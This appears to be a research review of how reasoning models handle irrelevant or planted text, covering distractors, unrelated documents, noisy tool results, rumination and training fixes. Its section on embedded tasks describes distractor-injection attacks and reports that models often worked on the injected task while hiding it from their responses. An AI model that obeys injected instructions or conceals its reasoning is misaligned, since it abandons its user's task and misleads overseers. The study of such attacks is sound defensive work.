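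Models failed to finish correct partial solutions partly because the remaining work was hard, but they also discarded answers they were given. On its own set of hard problems, the smallest DeepSeek distillation solved 43.0% when it saw 80% of a correct solution, although 46.2% of those partial solutions already contained the answer. Li and Goyal observed that models often rejected correct reasoning and switched to a wrong approach.

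Better recovery doesn't have to reduce guidability. In their own reinforcement learning experiment, guidability rose by 8.3 to 8.7 points as recoverability improved. Xu and colleagues also trained a model to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation, starting from a weaker model's bad actions. Its success rate in unfamiliar settings was 88.1%, compared with 79.9% after ordinary GRPO. The model had to use the simulation's replies to succeed, so learning to recover from bad actions evidently didn't stop it from using accurate outside information.

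The mix of training examples probably matters a lot. A model can earn rewards by distrusting every planted opening if all of them are wrong, or by continuing from every one if all are right. When Xu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on correct openings, its average score rose from 26.6% to 36.6%, less than the 39.6% it reached with ordinary GRPO. Peng, Chen and colleagues got better results in safety training by mixing flawed openings with ordinary prompts than by using flawed openings every time (*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, 2025). Including right, wrong and unrelated openings in the same training run would force a model to judge each one by its content.

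Recovery training can also make models write longer answers. During training, Xu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model averaged 1,843 tokens per answer, compared with 974 under ordinary GRPO. Von Recum and colleagues recommend that future training preserve appropriate doubt while limiting the extra text that recovery requires. Rewarding shorter recoveries could limit that text, but a model might then skip checking that it is still on the right question.

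## Distraction by irrelevant text in questions and tool results

In ordinary use, irrelevant text reaches a reasoning model through the question, through documents and tool results, and through the model's own digressions. Results from the few models that happen to appear in several papers give little reason to expect that a model's score on planted text predicts how it handles all of these. The comparison is limited to those models because most planted-text studies didn't check.

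### Extra facts in the question

In an early test, Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to a maths problem. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, made the number of distractors adjustable. Each problem starts as a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on others. A single path leads to the answer. The researchers attach extra nodes off that path as distractors, then use a template to turn the whole graph into sentences.

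In one easy example, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. The distractor is a sentence about the supermarkets on the Engineering Campus. Because the correct path is known, a program can check every step of a solution as well as the final answer.

The researchers tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems per condition. On five-step problems, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15 for xAI's Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Final-answer accuracy also fell, but it stayed higher than the share of solutions with every step correct. Planted-text tests usually score only the final answer, so their figures aren't comparable with these step-by-step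 scores.

Yang, Huang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok, they report a δ of 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones, and conclude that distractors do more harm when the reasoning is longer. That may be true, but the 0.49 doesn't fit their own scores. Grok's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, which implies a δ of about 0.13, whereas a δ of 0.49 would have raised it to an impossible 215%.

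These distractors look exactly like the relevant facts, so the model has to work out which facts it needs. It wouldn't have this difficulty with a paragraph about slavery in the middle of an algebra problem. Most of the six models were also ordinary language models, which don't write long chains of thought where they could notice a mistake.

Training on heavily distracting problems helped a great deal, at least for a small model. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 problems. When those problems were heavily distracting, the model got every step right on 78.0% of distracting test problems of familiar length, compared with 35.9% after training on clean ones, and it did no worse on clean test problems. But training on lightly distracting problems reduced accuracy on clean test problems of familiar length from 82.0% to 67.3%.

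### Unrelated sentences

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any maths problem. They had one model rewrite questions until DeepSeek V3, a cheaper non-reasoning model, got them wrong. They then tried the successful rewrites on DeepSeek-R1. From the ones that still worked, they took three general-purpose sentences: advice to save 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

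In the paper's test of 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% when irrelevant sentences were added, and the rate for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. But the higher figures count a problem as failed if *any* of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so each problem had three chances to fail. A model that errs at random 1.5% of the time will fail at least one of three independent attempts 4.4% of the time, and one that errs 2.8% of the time will do so about 8% of the time. The error rates could therefore have tripled even if the sentences had no effect, unless the baseline also allowed several attempts, which isn't clear.

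The figures for single sentences avoid this problem and show smaller effects. R1's error rate was 1.7 times the baseline with the savings advice and 2.0 times with the question about 175. The cat fact left R1's error rate unchanged (1.0 times the baseline) and raised the distilled model's by about a quarter, although the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The question about 175 isn't really irrelevant, since it proposes an answer. In one printed example, R1 found that a side of a triangle was 61 without the question. With the question added, it ran into contradictions and settled on 175, much as Garcia's models copied an answer stated in a supplied solution.

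Longer answers were far more common than wrong ones. With a sentence added, R1's response was more than 1.5 times as long as before in 28% of cases and more than twice as long in 16%. For OpenAI's o1, the shares were 26% and 10%. Some reruns of the unchanged question would also exceed these limits, so the added sentences don't account for all of the longer responses. Still, the pattern resembles what von Recum and colleagues found with planted encyclopedia passages, which increased most models' response length much more than they reduced accuracy.

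### Unrelated documents

A whole document does more damage. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of text to questions from 11 test sets: a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which is misleading text that a language model wrote to resemble the question. These are their results with a random document on two hard reasoning sets:

| Model | AIME 2025, clean | AIME 2025, with document | GPQA Diamond, clean | GPQA Diamond, with document |
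|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 63.2% | 79.0% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 76.0% | 69.8% | 81.6% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 93.0% | 86.7% | 78.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 56.0% | 46.2% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 8B | 41.0% | 31.1% | 30.0% | 17.4% |

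The average loss is 10 points on AIME and 12 on GPQA Diamond. An encyclopedia passage planted in the chain of thought lowered scores by 2 to 6 points compared with a correct step, so irrelevant text seems to do at least as much harm in the question as in the chain. Part of the gap arises because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that their models had already solved. The 8-billion-parameter distillation's score of 17.4% is also below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so some of its runs probably ended without a usable answer.

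The paper's headline loss of up to 80% depends partly on how the scores are averaged. Lee and colleagues combine the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. With a random document, the distilled model's harmonic mean falls by 64%, largely because one tool-use score dropped from 10.2% to 1.7%. An ordinary average of the same scores falls by 25%, still the largest loss of the seven models. With hard negatives, the 80% loss becomes 45% under an ordinary average.

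They also conclude that random text alone can undo a model's alignment, citing Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on a test of social bias. But in their table, 60.5% is Gemini's score with hard negatives, and its score with a random document is 90.0%.

As the irrelevant text became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains, apparently because they were checking whether the text was useful. Yang and colleagues found the opposite for short passages in the chain of thought. The results probably differ because a model reading a question has to decide what to use, and similar text is easier to use by mistake. A test that plants only unrelated passages is therefore a poor measure of how a model handles a plausible, slightly wrong document.

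### Tasks embedded in the input

Some irrelevant text also contains instructions for the model. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) embedded an unrelated task in the user's input, along with an instruction that conflicted with the model's real task. The tasks ranged from simple arithmetic to competition maths, coding and logic puzzles.

The abstract gives accuracy losses of up to 60%, but the results include much larger ones. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 89.2% to below 1% with every type of task. Qwen3-8B fell from 84.0% to at most 12.8%, and Qwen3-4B from 80.3% to between 7.9% and 23.1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell much less, from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%.

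The difficulty of the embedded task made little difference, and in many cases it made little difference whether there was a task at all. With ordinary prompt injection, which included the conflicting instruction but no problem to solve, R1 still scored below 1% and Qwen3-8B scored 1.6%. These losses therefore seem to depend mostly on whose instructions a model follows. Among the planted texts, the off-topic opening is the closest equivalent, because it also gives the model a new task.

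Two models appear both here and in Li and Goyal's study, and their results show that a planted-text score can be a poor predictor of this kind of failure. On maths problems, Qwen3-8B recovered from planted reasoning 85.9% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation 81.4% of the time. With a task embedded in the input, Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 fell from 94.4% to an average of 20%, while the distillation's fell only from 87.2% to 69%. But the distillation lost the most when Lee and colleagues added a random document. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that a model's resistance to a harmful request planted in its reasoning did not track its resistance to the same request from the user.

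A model's response doesn't always show that it was distracted. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 classify the failures. In 75% of R1's failures and 30% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the model worked on the embedded task in its chain of thought but gave no hint of it in its response.

### Training models to ignore embedded tasks

Zhang and colleagues also trained four open models to ignore such tasks. They collected responses to prompts with embedded tasks, then used a judge model to separate the correct, undistracted ones from the rest. They first trained the models to imitate about 5,100 good responses, then trained them on 1,500 pairs of good and bad responses with direct preference optimization, which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

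With tasks embedded in the input, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 4.5% to 57.8% on MMLU-Redux and from 28.3% to 76.0% on maths. The 8-billion-parameter distillation, which had less to regain, rose from 30.2% to 39.0% on MMLU-Redux. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's gain came from imitation, which alone raised its accuracy to 55.8%, while training only on the pairs left it at 4.9%. Even the fully trained model remained well short of the 84.0% it had scored with no embedded task. The training used the same types of task as the test, so the model may have learned to recognise those types in particular.

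Lee and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to imitate responses to questions with irrelevant text. Its combined score with a random document fell from 35.7 to 21.2, which they attribute to the model forgetting other skills. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues filtered their training data heavily, or because learning to ignore a stray command is easier than learning to judge whether a document is relevant.

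Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers raised the same score slightly, to 38.1. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information in the input worked better. The paper lists 55.5 for this version, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in its table is 44.6. Planted-text training could similarly reward a model for restating the question it was asked after the unrelated text.

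Zhang and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning with checkable answers makes models more distractible, but their table shows the opposite. The model labelled as having had this training scores higher with every type of embedded task, by up to 12 points, and slightly lower without one. Either the column labels or the conclusion must be wrong, so the comparison can't establish how this training affects distractibility.

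### Text that arrives from tools

A tool result is closer to planted text in that it can arrive after the model has started work. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on customer service, everyday tasks and search. They altered either the tool results or the user's messages, while keeping every task solvable. Average accuracy fell by 20.8%. On the customer service tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 61% with altered tool results and to 72% with altered user messages.

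Only part of this effect is distraction, because the altered tool results included failed calls, missing data, false information and misleading content as well as irrelevant text. Failed calls did the most damage, and irrelevant text did comparatively little. The researchers also tuned the alterations to be as harmful as possible to a strong model, so the average is closer to what happens in bad conditions than in typical ones.

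Alterations in the middle of a task hurt most models' performance more than early or late ones. Planted reasoning, by contrast, does the most harm at the very start of the chain. Tool use has no real counterpart to that condition, so the scores for text planted partway through are more relevant to someone building an agent.

The other big difference is that software normally labels tool results. Models seem to infer who wrote a text largely from its position, as in Hao and colleagues' tests, so a label should make it easier for them to treat the text as outside material.

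But a label can also make a model more likely to trust the text. An agent often has no other way to find out whether a booking went through or what a file contains, so it can't simply distrust its tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that this trust partly explains why tools such as a retriever and a calculator improved models' scores on clean questions but lowered them when the input contained irrelevant text. Once a model had acted on something irrelevant, its later searches could bring in more irrelevant text.

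We can only guess how much the label matters. With an open model, a tester could measure this by placing the same encyclopedia paragraph at the same point in the same task, once as a tool result and once as unlabelled text in the chain of thought. If the labelled version does much less harm, planted-text scores overstate the harm from an irrelevant search result.

### Digressions the model starts itself

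In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) studied undisturbed chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the model tends to ruminate. It keeps returning to ways of framing the problem that it has already explored, sometimes repeating itself word for word, which keeps it from trying anything new.

A ruminating model is stuck but still working on its question. In many planted-text runs, the model recovers by remarking that the text is about a different topic, but that remark would be false here. A ruminating model needs to notice that it is repeating earlier reasoning, and no test that plants an encyclopedia passage measures whether it does.

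R1 also has a "sweet spot" for the length of its reasoning, beyond which more can make its answers worse, and its correct chains tend to be shorter. A model that is stuck will also write more, so the extra length may result from the model's difficulty with the problem. These findings therefore don't establish that long chains fail because the model gets distracted.

A planted passage is an imperfect stand-in for a model's own digressions. Planted text changes the subject abruptly, while a model can drift away in small steps that each follow sensibly from the last, so there may be no single line at which "Wait" is the obvious thing to write.

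Planted text also often comes from a source other than the tested model. G. and Lindsey measured uncertainty when chat models continued another model's text. A model's own digression wouldn't cause that uncertainty, and Macar and colleagues' results suggest that it would also have more influence on the model. Tests that plant encyclopedia passages therefore probably overstate how well a model would recover from its own tangent. Li and Goyal took their passages from the tested model's other chains, which avoids the difference in style, but the change of subject is just as abrupt.

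The tester also chooses where to put the passage, regardless of how the reasoning is progressing. A model probably digresses most when it is stuck, so to resume the question it has to return to the part it couldn't do. But in most planted-text tests, the model returns to a problem it has already shown it can solve.

However, a passage planted at the very start may make a model look more distractible than it is, because a natural digression usually comes after the model has restated its question. Keeping that restatement greatly improved recovery in Li and Goyal's experiment.

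A more direct test would use the model's real digressions. A tester could generate many undisturbed chains, find the ones that go off topic, cut each a few sentences after that point, and sample several continuations. The tester could then compare the share of continuations that return to the question with the same model's planted-text score. A dozen or so models would be enough to show whether the two measures are strongly related. Although Yang and colleagues consider mistakes in undisturbed chains hard to locate, a judge model could probably find where a chain changes subject. Rumination would be harder to locate, because rechecking a step is often useful at first and becomes pointless by about the fourth time.
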